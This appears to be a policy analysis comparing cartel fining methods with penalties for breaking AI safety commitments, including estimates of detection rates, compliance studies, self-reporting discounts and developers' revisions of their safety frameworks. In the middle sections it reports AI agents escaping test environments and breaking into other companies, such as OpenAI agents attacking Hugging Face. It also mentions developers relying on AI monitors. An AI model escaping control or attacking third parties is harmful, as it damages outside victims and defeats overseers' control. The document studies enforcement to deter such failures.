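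1. Take a share, up to 30%, of the company's yearly sales of the product in the area affected.
2. Multiply by the number of years the company took part.
3. Add an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of one year's sales, so that even a short cartel is expensive.
4. Raise or lower the result for such things as repeat offences or a minor role.
5. Limit it to 10% of the company's turnover, which may include the turnover of its parent group.
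6. Take off any discounts for confessing or settling.

In *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases*, Gentile, Reims and Petrov reviewed how the Commission applied these steps up to mid-2020. The Commission used a share of 15% to 17% in most cartel cases and nearly always set the entry fee at the same percentage. It could also raise fines on companies with very large sales of other products, usually by 10% or 20%. The guidelines permit a further increase to make the fine exceed the company's gain, but the Commission seems never to have used that power.

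Neither method changed much in 2025 or 2026. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) raised some sales thresholds in the price-fixing guideline for inflation, including the lowest, which rose from $1 million to $1.5 million. These thresholds affect the sentences of individuals, not the 20% rule for companies. The changes were due to take effect on 1 November 2026 unless Congress intervened, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice* (2026). The European Commission planned to propose a revision of the law behind its fining powers in the third quarter of 2026, and member states would agree to it in 2027 at the earliest, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). No proposal appears to have come out by early December 2026.

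The table compares the two methods using a hypothetical cartel of four equal companies that lasts five years and overcharges buyers by 10% of the selling price. One member has 2,000 employees, a turnover of €2 billion and yearly sales of €100 million in the cartel's product. Its senior managers took part and it does not cooperate, so its US culpability score is 9. The comparison treats dollars as equal to euros and assumes that all the sales fall under whichever law is being applied.

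| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sales counted | €500 million over five years | €100 million, the last full year |
| Starting amount | 20%, or €100 million | 16% for each of five years, or €80 million |
| Next step | Multiply by 1.8 to 3.6 | Add an entry fee of €16 million |
| Result | €180 million to €360 million | €96 million |
| Ceiling | €400 million, if the court counts the whole cartel's gain of €200 million | €200 million |
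| Victims' damages | €150 million (three times the overcharge) | €50 million (the overcharge) |
| Total | €330 million to €510 million | €146 million |

The company gained €50 million. If it pays the penalties in full whenever it is caught, the cartel is unprofitable when the probability of detection is above 10% to 15% under the American penalties, or above 34% under the European ones. If the overcharge were 20% of the selling price, those thresholds would rise to between 15% and 21% in the United States and 51% in Europe, because the fines do not rise with the overcharge.

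The European ceiling matters most for companies that sell little besides the cartel's product. If this company's turnover were €150 million, the ceiling would cut its fine from €96 million to €15 million, well below its gain. Gentile and colleagues count 40 companies whose fines the Commission reduced for this reason. For example, the ceiling limited the fines of three members of a 14-year cartel in capacitors, an electronic component, according to CMS's *European Commission imposes fine of €254 million on capacitor cartel*. A ceiling would limit fines on a single-product AI developer in the same way, and the ceilings in the AI Act and the GDPR are lower.

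### How often authorities catch cartels

Nobody can count the cartels that authorities never found, so economists have estimated detection rates from the ones that were found. In 1991 Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard studied 184 price-fixing conspiracies prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 1988 and concluded that the chance of being caught in a given year was at most 13% to 17%. In 2008 Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal used a similar method on cartels that the European Commission had punished since 1969 and got about 13%.

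The method relies on how long the caught cartels had lasted. If they lasted seven years on average, and the risk of ending was the same every year, about one in seven running cartels ended each year. Some of those must have collapsed without being caught, so authorities caught at most about 14% of running cartels a year.

Over several years, a cartel's chance of being caught is higher than the yearly detection rate. At 15% a year, a cartel that plans to run for five years has a 56% chance of being caught before it ends. Someone who mistook the yearly rate for this chance would multiply the harm by 6.7, which is far too much. Dividing the harm by 56% would make the penalty too small, because a cartel caught in its second year pays for only two years of harm, while one that lasts all five years uncaught pays nothing. The table shows the multiplier that makes a five-year cartel pay for all its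 harm on average, assuming nobody discovers it after it ends.

| Chance of being caught each year | Chance of being caught within five years | Share of the harm that a caught cartel pays for, on average | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 56% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 41% | 28% | 3.6 |
| 5% | 23% | 14% | 6.9 |

At the detection rates Bryant and Eckard estimated, trebling damages is about right for a five-year cartel. But their estimate is an upper limit, and the multiplier needed rises quickly as the detection rate falls.

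Samples of caught cartels also contain too many careless ones. Suppose that 50 of every 100 cartels are careless and have a 15% chance of being caught each year, while the other 50 use codes and private phones and have a 1% chance. Over five years, authorities would catch about 28 careless cartels and two careful ones. An economist looking at those 30 would conclude that the yearly rate was close to 15%, which would mean that 56% of all cartels were caught within five years. Only 30% were, and each careful cartel had about a 5% chance of being caught in that time.

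In 2014, Peter Ormosi tried to estimate the detection rate for cartels with a method that ecologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist can catch 100, mark them and put them back. If 10 of the next 100 fish caught have marks, the lake probably holds about 1,000. Ormosi treated companies that the European Commission caught more than once as the marked fish, and estimated that it discovered less than a fifth of the companies that took part in cartels.

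This method can also give a wrong estimate, because being caught can change a company's chance of being caught again. If the Commission watches past offenders more closely, it will catch them more often than other companies, and the estimate will be too high. If past offenders hide better or stop offending, the estimate will be too low. Ormosi allowed for differences between companies, but no statistical method can fully make up for having data only on violations that were detected.

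The difference between yearly and lifetime detection rates matters for AI commitments that a company can break for a long time. As with a cartel, the chance of catching a developer that trains on a customer's documents year after year depends on how long it continues. An early release is a single event that lasts 90 days, so the 25% in the example is already the chance that it ever ends in a penalty and needs no conversion.

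### Whether cartel penalties are high enough

The European Commission imposed more than €42 billion in antitrust fines between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). Whether that is enough depends on how much cartels overcharge and how often authorities catch them.

The American estimate of 10% of the selling price now looks low. The European Commission quotes an OECD study that put the median price increase at 15% to 20%, with a high of over 50%. John Connor and Robert Lande collected hundreds of estimates from economic studies and court verdicts, and found averages of 31% and 49% in two sets of sources, with medians nearer 25%. In 2015 Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni reanalysed Connor's data, correcting for differences in method, a few extreme values that pulled up the average, and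 the tendency for studies finding large effects to get published. They put both the average and the median at about 16%.

These percentages are increases over the competitive price, so they must be converted to shares of the selling price to compare them with the American rule. A 16% increase is about 14% of the selling price, and a 25% increase is 20%. The Sentencing Commission chose its minimum fine of 15% of sales so that fines would exceed the average overcharge. That minimum just exceeds the overcharge on Boyer and Kotchoni's figures but is below Connor and Lande's median.

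In 2012 Connor and Lande added up all American penalties for cartels, including private damages and a dollar value for prison time, and compared the total with the amount needed to deter them. They concluded that penalties were only 9% to 21% as large as they should be and that the United States should increase them fivefold. Boyer and Kotchoni, with Marie-Laure Allain and Jean-Pierre Ponssard, reached a different conclusion about Europe, in work that called underdeterrence a myth. They argued that many calculations ignore how a cartel develops over time. A company decides each year whether to stay in the cartel, and if it is caught it also loses future cartel profits. After accounting for this, they found that many of the European Commission's recent fines were already high enough.

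Both sides depend on guesses about detection. If the overcharge is €50 million and the detection probability *p* is 40%, the right penalty for the company in the table is about €125 million, and both the American and European totals exceed it. If *p* is 14%, the right penalty is about €360 million, so the American total is roughly right and the European total is less than half of what it should be. A company choosing between these two views would gain more from a better estimate of *p* than of the overcharge, since the published overcharges differ by a factor of about two and the detection rates by more.

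### Repeat offenders and confessions

If the penalties were high enough, companies that had paid them would not usually offend again. The Commission can increase a fine by up to 100% for each earlier offence, but its usual increase has been 50% or 60%. Gentile and colleagues report one increase of 100%, for the chemicals company Akzo Nobel. The company's many earlier cartels showed that the first penalties had not changed its conduct.

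The wider record on repeat offending is disputed. Connor counted several hundred companies worldwide that had taken part in more than one cartel. Three US Justice Department officials, Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett, argued in 2011 that companies convicted in the United States had not reoffended since 1999. Both claims can be true, because Connor's count includes large companies that belonged to several cartels at once, while the officials asked whether a company had joined a new cartel after its sentence. The officials' evidence also covers only discovered cartels.

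Authorities now find most cartels because a member confesses. The first member to bring the European Commission enough evidence pays no fine, and the next can have its fine cut by up to half. Gentile and colleagues found that the Commission had given full immunity in 52 cartels, and that companies had reported most of the cases. The company that revealed the capacitor cartel avoided a fine of €32 million.

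Nathan Miller studied the effect of leniency in the United States, which made its leniency policy much more generous in 1993. If leniency makes detection easier, discoveries should jump at first and then fall below their old level as fewer cartels form, and this is roughly what happened. Miller estimated in 2009 that the policy raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which new cartels formed by 59%. Raising detection that much, for example from a 10% chance of being caught each year to about 16%, deters cartels as much as a large increase in fines.

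Leniency works well on cartels because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that breaks a promise alone has no such fear, so it will confess only if the reduced penalty is smaller than the expected penalty for staying silent. With a €160 million penalty and a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is €40 million, so the discount would have to be more than 75%. The American guidelines give a smaller discount. A company that reports itself before the government is about to find out loses 5 points from its culpability score. For the company in the table, that would lower the score from 9 to 4 and the fine from €180–360 million to €80–160 million.

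Penalties for hiding evidence can also be too small. Sony was the only company whose fine the Commission had raised for obstruction by mid-2020. The Commission raised it by 30% because staff refused to answer questions during an inspection and an employee shredded documents from a file labelled "Competitors Pricing". If destroying documents halves a company's chance of being caught, a 30% larger fine still leaves its expected fine 35% lower than if it had kept them.

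### Trebling and the early release

If a legislature copied the Clayton Act's treble damages for AI deployment commitments, the large developer in the early-release example would owe three times the €40 million harm, or €120 million. With a detection probability *p* of 25%, its expected penalty would be €30 million, €10 million less than the harm. The expected penalty covers the harm only if *p* is at least one third. If the developer paid five years after the breach and could earn 10% a year in the meantime, the €120 million would be worth about €75 million at the time of the breach, and *p* would have to be at least 54%.

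Trebling would not stop the large developer, which gains €180 million and would still be €60 million ahead even if it were certain to pay the trebled €120 million. Trebling has no effect on the small developer either, because it can raise at most €30 million, less than the untrebled €40 million.

A fixed multiplier is less harmful in cartel cases than Craswell's objection to constant multipliers might suggest, because a company either fixes prices with its rivals or does not, and a court is unlikely to mistake a careful competitor for a cartel member. A release before a fixed date is just as clear a breach, but it is harder to tell whether a company has broken a promise of "adequate" monitoring.

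Unlike treble damages, the fining methods let AI regulators set a penalty without proving the harm. Suppose the large developer's new model brings in €2 billion a year, or about €493 million in the 90 days before the tests would have ended. The American method starts from 20% of those sales, which is €99 million. With the highest culpability score, the fine is €197 million to €395 million. The expected fine is €49 million to €99 million, which is more than the harm but less than the gain. The European method counts any period under six months as half a year and leaves out the entry fee for such a short breach. At 15% of sales, the fine is €150 million and the expected fine is €37.5 million.

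Basing the fine on affected sales also keeps a supermarket from paying far more than a software company for skipping the same tests, because only sales of the product in question count. But a cartel's harm rises with its sales because every sale carries an overcharge, while the damage an untested model does to strangers has no such link to the developer's sales. A free downloadable model has no sales, and neither did the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face while the company was still testing them internally. For breaches like these, the fine would be zero unless the law set a minimum.

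## How likely a broken AI commitment is to be found out

A fine based on sales spares a regulator from proving the harm, but it deters only if someone discovers the breach and makes the developer pay. The detection probability *p* covers four events: someone notices the breach, investigators tie it to the developer, an authority brings a case, and the penalty survives any appeal. Each one depends on the one before, so their chances multiply. For the early-release example, suppose the chances are 60%, 80%, 70% and 75%:

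*p* = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.252, or about 25%.

In this illustration, of every 100 such breaches, someone notices 60, investigators tie 48 to a developer, an authority brings about 34 cases, and 25 end in a penalty that stands. The numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones for AI commitments. The table changes one value at a time to show how the multiplier changes.

| What changes | *p* | Multiplier, 1/*p* | Penalty for €40 million of harm |
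|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.2% | 4.0 | €159 million |
| Chance that someone notices rises from 60% to 90% | 37.8% | 2.6 | €106 million |
| Chance that someone notices falls from 60% to 10% | 4.2% | 23.8 | €952 million |
| Chance of tying the breach to the developer falls from 80% to 40% | 12.6% | 7.9 | €317 million |
| Chance that an authority brings a case falls from 70% to 30% | 10.8% | 9.3 | €370 million |
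| Chance that the penalty survives appeal falls from 75% to 50% | 16.8% | 6.0 | €238 million |

Halving any of the four chances doubles the multiplier. In Amazon's GDPR case, the regulator found the breach, proved it and imposed a fine, but lost the fine on appeal. But the chance that anyone notices probably varies most from one breach to another, because some breaches happen in public and others leave a trace only on the developer's own computers.

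### What outsiders have noticed so far

The clearest evidence comes from the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI says it discovered only when the victim told it days later. The California Attorney General also alleges that, in the weeks before, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. If so, a regulator relying on OpenAI's incident reports would have found nothing at the time, because OpenAI had not yet written any.

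California says the figure of more than 80 losses of control during testing comes from OpenAI itself. It also says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, which described only select incidents and only in outline. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that, according to the attorney general's office, only 27 of the incidents were public when it sued. Radar Digital is a small outlet and the only one found to give that figure.

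If both numbers are right, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. Using 34% instead of 60% for the chance that someone notices would lower *p* to about 14% and raise the multiplier from four to seven. This estimate is rough at best, because losing control of an agent does not always mean that it attacked anyone or that OpenAI broke a promise, and the count leaves out any incidents OpenAI missed. Besides publishing its reports, OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations and set up a process for disclosing more (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

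OpenAI isn't the only developer with such incidents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an investigation by Anthropic into unintended actions by its models, a Reuters story from September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and a BBC story that Meta had said its AI hacked another company. Break-ins are among the easier failures to notice because the victim has a reason to investigate. When an incident stays inside a developer's systems, finding it depends on the developer's own monitoring. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

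### What the compliance studies measured

Several groups of researchers have compared what AI companies do with what they promised. In the most direct test, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

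The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The weakest area was protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

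A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found a breach. A company might protect its weights very well and say nothing about it, for good security reasons. Some points were also too easy to get, since a company that makes no audio or images passed the indicators on labelling them. The scores therefore measure how much an outsider can verify, and for nearly half the indicators an outsider could verify nothing.

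Scores also vary widely between groups of companies. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. Company size doesn't explain the gap, because the lower-scoring group includes Apple, Nvidia and IBM. If outsiders can verify less about some companies than about others, the right penalty multiplier may differ between two companies that break the same promise.

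Vague promises make it hard to say what counts as a breach. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgments, partly because of how the commitments were worded. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same problem in the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They graded each framework on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone broke such a promise. The grades cover only what companies promised, so a company could score 8% and still keep every promise it made.

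A developer can also weaken a commitment before breaking it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' frameworks. For 64% of the significant changes, someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account did not mention even the general type of commitment. Leaving aside newly added commitments, three-quarters of the changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Developers left 70% of the weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

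Zhu used language models for most of the coding, and no other person checked it independently. When two other models recoded a sample, their rates were a few percentage points lower, so the finding is fairly robust, though not the exact percentages.

These edits matter because a developer that changes "will finish outside testing" to "will normally finish outside testing" before launch has broken no commitment, so *p* is zero however good the monitoring. In Zhu's sample, OpenAI replaced its promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that lets OpenAI decide, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this. California gives large developers 30 days to publish a changed framework with a justification. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which many developers have signed, requires signatories to send the AI Office each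 update within five business days.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the same retreat. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models neared dangerous thresholds. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators using evidence up to June 2026, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. The changes to the pledges are easier to confirm than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

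### Breaches anyone can see and breaches nobody can

Some commitments are easy to check from outside. OpenAI's agreement with California required its non-profit foundation to appoint, within a year, a director who does not also sit on the company's board. The foundation did so in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of the company. A missed deadline would have been obvious to everyone. Missing documents are also easy to count. Cambridge-led researchers found published formal safety and evaluation documents for only four of 30 leading AI agents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, but a missing document is a breach only if the developer had promised or owed one.

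Nobody outside a developer can see that it skipped an internal test. If there is only a 10% chance that someone notices, and the other three chances stay the same, *p* is 4.2% and the right multiplier is about 24. If a developer fails to publish a report, noticing the breach and tying it to the developer are both certain, so *p* is 70% × 75%, or 52.5%, and the right multiplier is 1.9.

No single multiplier can suit both unpublished reports and skipped tests. If the penalty is four times the harm, a developer that doesn't publish its report pays 2.1 times the harm on average, and one that skips the test pays about a sixth of the harm. That would encourage developers to publish every document on time and skimp on the tests behind them. California's maximum penalty has the same flaw, since it is $1 million per violation whether a developer fails to publish its framework or secretly ignores it.

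A legislature could set a separate multiplier for hidden breaches, but it would have to guess a very small probability. If the chance that someone notices is 15%, the penalty for €40 million of harm is €635 million. If it is 5%, the penalty is €1.9 billion. Both exceed the €600 million that the AI Act allows for the large developer, and the threefold difference between them comes from a guess that nobody can check. For hidden breaches, it makes more sense to raise *p* than to keep raising *F*.

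### Raising the chance instead of the fine

The European Commission can already demand as much access to a model as the provider's own staff have, but it has to decide which providers to examine. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Commission has indicated that it will concentrate on whether companies that signed the code of practice follow it, and that signatories can expect "increased trust". A signatory's breaches may be easier to notice, because checking a company against a detailed text is easier than checking it against a general duty. But more trust could mean fewer inspections, which would make breaches harder to notice.

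Regular audits are better at exposing hidden breaches because they don't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments let developers define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of developers' safety and security practices. Suppose an auditor who compares the promised tests with dated logs would spot 60% of skipped tests. If there is already a 10% chance that someone notices a skipped test, adding the audit raises it to 64% and reduces the multiplier from 24 to 3.7. An auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract may be less thorough, which is a reason for the regulator to choose the auditor even if the developer pays.

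Employees know more than any auditor. If 20 people know that a developer skipped a test and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 46%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 6%, the combined chance rises to 71%. Colleagues influence each other, so the true figures would be lower, but a small change in how safe people feel can still make a big difference. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report violations of the Act. Companies can discourage reports in other ways. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta had undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

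Paying informants a share of the fine gives them a reason to take the risk of reporting, but only if the fine is large. Under section 21F of the US Securities Exchange Act, a whistleblower whose information leads to penalties above $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. For a €160 million penalty, that would be €16 million to €48 million, enough to make up for a lost career. Under the same rule, a whistleblower would receive nothing for a single violation of SB 53, because the maximum penalty is $1 million and the rule requires more. Smalley reports that California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant in its suit against OpenAI, so a bounty there would depend on how many violations the court counts.

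Whistleblower rewards also have drawbacks. An employee who expects a share of the fine may wait for the harm to grow before reporting it, or go to the regulator about a problem that a colleague could have fixed quickly. Weak tips also take up investigators' time.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every change to a framework and whether it strengthens or weakens a promise, which would be much cheaper. This would not reveal a skipped test, but investigators could use the list to see which promise applied on the day of the breach.

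### When more monitoring does not help

Spending more on detection can fail even if the technology works. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model a regulator that chooses how good its monitoring will be and a company that decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and penalises the company, the company can either stop or pay to redesign the violation into a new form that the regulator has to detect again.

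When the law limits the size of penalties, the game can settle in one of three ways: the company complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely. Better monitoring with AI can get a company to stop when caught instead of redesigning indefinitely, but only if the regulator invests enough to pass a threshold. Below the threshold, the regulator does more work and detects more violations, but the company keeps redesigning and total harm may not fall. The threshold rises if the company can also use AI to make redesign cheaper.

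The paper is theoretical and has no data from real regulators, but the pattern could plausibly arise with AI commitments. Suppose a regulator penalises a developer for releasing a model before outside testers finish. For its next model, the developer hires a friendly firm to run a two-day test and calls that outside testing, so the regulator has to prove a different breach.

A shortage of staff can also cause what the paper calls congestion. Suppose the authority can bring only 34 cases a year. If someone notices 90 of the same 100 breaches instead of 60, investigators have 72 traceable breaches instead of 48. But the authority still brings 34 cases and 25 still end in a lasting penalty, so the detection probability doesn't change.

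Jin and colleagues find that false alarms then matter as much as the rate of detection. Suppose 1,000 promises are due for checking in a year, companies have broken 20 of them, and an AI system flags 90% of the breaches and 10% of the other promises. It then raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones. If staff have time to review 30 alerts picked at random, they find about five breaches. Flagging every breach would still leave them finding about five. Halving the false alarms would raise that to about eight, and doubling the staff would raise it to about nine.

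### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that the state can offer violators a large discount for reporting themselves without weakening deterrence. It sets the fine for self-reporting at or slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent, which is €40 million for the €160 million penalty. A developer then faces the same average cost for breaking its promise as before, so it is no more tempted to do so. The state doesn't have to investigate developers that come forward, and a developer that dislikes risk gets a known fine instead of an uncertain one.

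The discount also doesn't fix a penalty that is too low to start with. The large developer would release early, report itself, pay €40 million and keep €140 million. If the full penalty were €760 million, the expected penalty would be €190 million, and the regulator could charge a developer that reports itself €185 million. A developer that had broken its commitment would then have good reason to report itself, but it would have no reason to break the commitment, because the €185 million charge is more than the €180 million it would gain by releasing early.

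The offer of a lower penalty for confessing has to expire quickly. Suppose six months pass without a complaint, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will ever notice the breach. Its expected penalty for staying silent has fallen from €40 million to under €7 million, so it will not pay €40 million to confess. A deadline of a few days after the breach, or after the developer discovers it, avoids this.

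Discovery is the harder condition to meet for AI, since OpenAI says it did not know about the Hugging Face attack until the victim called. Kaplow and Shavell's discount for self-reporting gives a developer little reason to look for its own breaches, because a developer that knows about a breach and reports it pays about as much as an unaware developer pays on average. A deeper discount would reward developers for looking, but it would also lower the expected penalty for a breach. A separate penalty for failing to monitor would avoid that trade-off, and an auditor could check for monitoring without waiting for an incident.

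SB 53 currently makes silence cheaper than reporting. Suppose a developer breaks its framework and this causes an incident it must report. If it reports the incident, it gives the attorney general the evidence and is almost certain to face a penalty of up to $1 million. If it stays silent, it risks a second violation and up to $2 million in total, but at a 25% probability of detection the expected penalty is at most $500,000. The penalty section ties the amount to the severity of the violation and includes no reduction for coming forward, so the attorney general would have to settle for less than half the $1 million maximum before reporting made financial sense.

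## Whether heavy penalties make developers promise less or take too much care

A developer can also avoid a penalty by never making the promise. SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework contains. If California raised the penalty for an early release from $1 million to $900 million, some developers would wait for their outside testers to finish, and others would remove the commitment to outside testing from their frameworks. Cartel law doesn't have this problem, because no company can opt out of the ban on price-fixing.

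### When a promise is worth making

Suppose a promise brings the developer a benefit *V*, such as customers who trust it more, and costs *C* to keep. Suppose also that a developer that keeps its promise still has a chance *q* of paying the penalty by mistake. An honest developer makes the promise only if

*V* > *C* + *qF*.

In the early-release example, *C* is the same €180 million as *G*, because a developer that waits for its testers gives up the gain from launching early. To stop the developer breaking its promise, the penalty also has to exceed *G*/(*p* − *q*), as it did when courts made mistakes. Together, the two conditions give a range of workable penalties:

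*G*/(*p* − *q*) < *F* < (*V* − *C*)/*q*.

This range can be empty. If *p* is 25%, *q* is 5% and *V* is €200 million, the penalty must be above €900 million to make the large developer wait and below €400 million to make the promise worth offering. The table compares the developer's average profit with what it would earn by making no promise and launching early.

| Penalty | Chance of a mistaken penalty | Profit if it promises and waits | Profit if it promises and launches early | What it does |
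|---|---|---|---|---|
| €160 million | 5% | €12 million | €160 million | Promises, then launches early |
| €950 million | 5% | a loss of €27.5 million | a loss of €37.5 million | Makes no promise |
| €950 million | 1% | €10.5 million | a loss of €37.5 million | Promises and waits |

Under the light penalty, the developer makes a promise that customers rely on and then breaks it, which may be worse than making no promise. The heavy penalty works only if courts rarely make mistakes.

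Even if courts never make mistakes, a heavy penalty can discourage a developer from making a promise when it doesn't know what keeping it will cost. Suppose waiting for testers costs €20 million in most years, but €180 million in the one year in ten when a rival is about to launch. Under a very heavy penalty, the developer always waits, at an average cost of €36 million a year. Under a €160 million penalty that it has a one-in-four chance of paying, it waits in ordinary years and breaks its promise in the tenth, when its expected penalty is €40 million. Its average cost is then €22 million a year. A developer that values the promise at €30 million a year would make it only under the lighter penalty, and its customers would get testing in nine years out of ten instead of never.

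A draft post on the LessWrong forum, *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* (2026), applies similar conditions to an international agreement that developers can choose to join. The forum automatically rejected the draft under its rule against AI-written text, but the algebra is simple and correct. The post's numbers are invented, and the amounts could be in billions of euros. Joining is worth 0.48, following the rules costs 0.20 and the fine is 1.46. Members who cheat have a 50% chance of paying the fine, and honest members have a 6% chance. The table shows what happens when one number changes by half.

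| Change | Honest member's advantage over staying out | Honest member's advantage over cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Fine 50% larger | 0.149 | 0.514 |
| Fine 50% smaller | 0.236 | −0.129 |
| Cheats 50% more likely to pay | 0.192 | 0.557 |
| Mistaken penalties 50% less likely | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Joining worth 50% less | −0.048 | 0.192 |

A larger fine and better detection both deter cheating, but only the larger fine makes joining less attractive. In this example, the fine would have to more than triple before honest developers stayed out, so the benefit of joining matters more than the size of the fine.

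The model assumes that better detection does not harm honest members. But a regulator that caught more cheats by accepting weaker evidence would also punish more honest members by mistake. At this fine, no honest developer would join if its chance of a mistaken penalty were above 19%.

### What developers have done with their promises

No public evidence shows that a developer has weakened a promise because it feared a fine. Developers have weakened or avoided promises in several ways that fit the inequality, but other explanations fit too.

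SB 53 makes it easy to weaken a promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that a company can drop a commitment just by publishing an update.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a legal compliance document separate from their existing safety policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can go beyond legal requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which aims to meet "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go further. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance document as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

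The inequality predicts this split, with modest promises in the document that carries a penalty and ambitious ones elsewhere. But neither company gives penalties as its reason, and a $1 million penalty gives companies of their size little reason to split their promises this way. A single compliance document also makes it easier to comply with several laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and listed monetary penalties for broken frameworks among the requirements it supported. Moving a promise to a voluntary document doesn't remove all legal risk, since SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

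Anthropic made a much bigger change on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if its models reached a new level of dangerous ability before the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. Stronger safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

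Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for changing its commitment to pause dangerous AI development: tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, the political climate is hostile to regulation, and one company would struggle to meet the highest requirements alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

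Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very damaging pause with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He also argues that rigid promises can push staff to follow the letter of a rule and neglect more useful safety work.

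None of these accounts mentions fines. The expense of keeping the promise, *C*, explains the change better than the penalty, *F*. Karnofsky's experience still matters for the design of penalties, because a company has a reason not to find a danger if its own finding triggers a heavy burden. Fining a developer for releasing a model it has judged dangerous would create the same pressure, while fining it for releasing a model before outside testers have signed their report would not.

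The old promise was also weaker than many people thought, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. In the LessWrong comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic reports that Anthropic employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as binding, and argues that a promise a company can change at any time is not a commitment. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not have followed, but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

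Voluntary policies are easy to change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026, compared with four in the previous 29 months. A new version isn't necessarily weaker, however.

Some developers have declined to make commitments that regulators proposed. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

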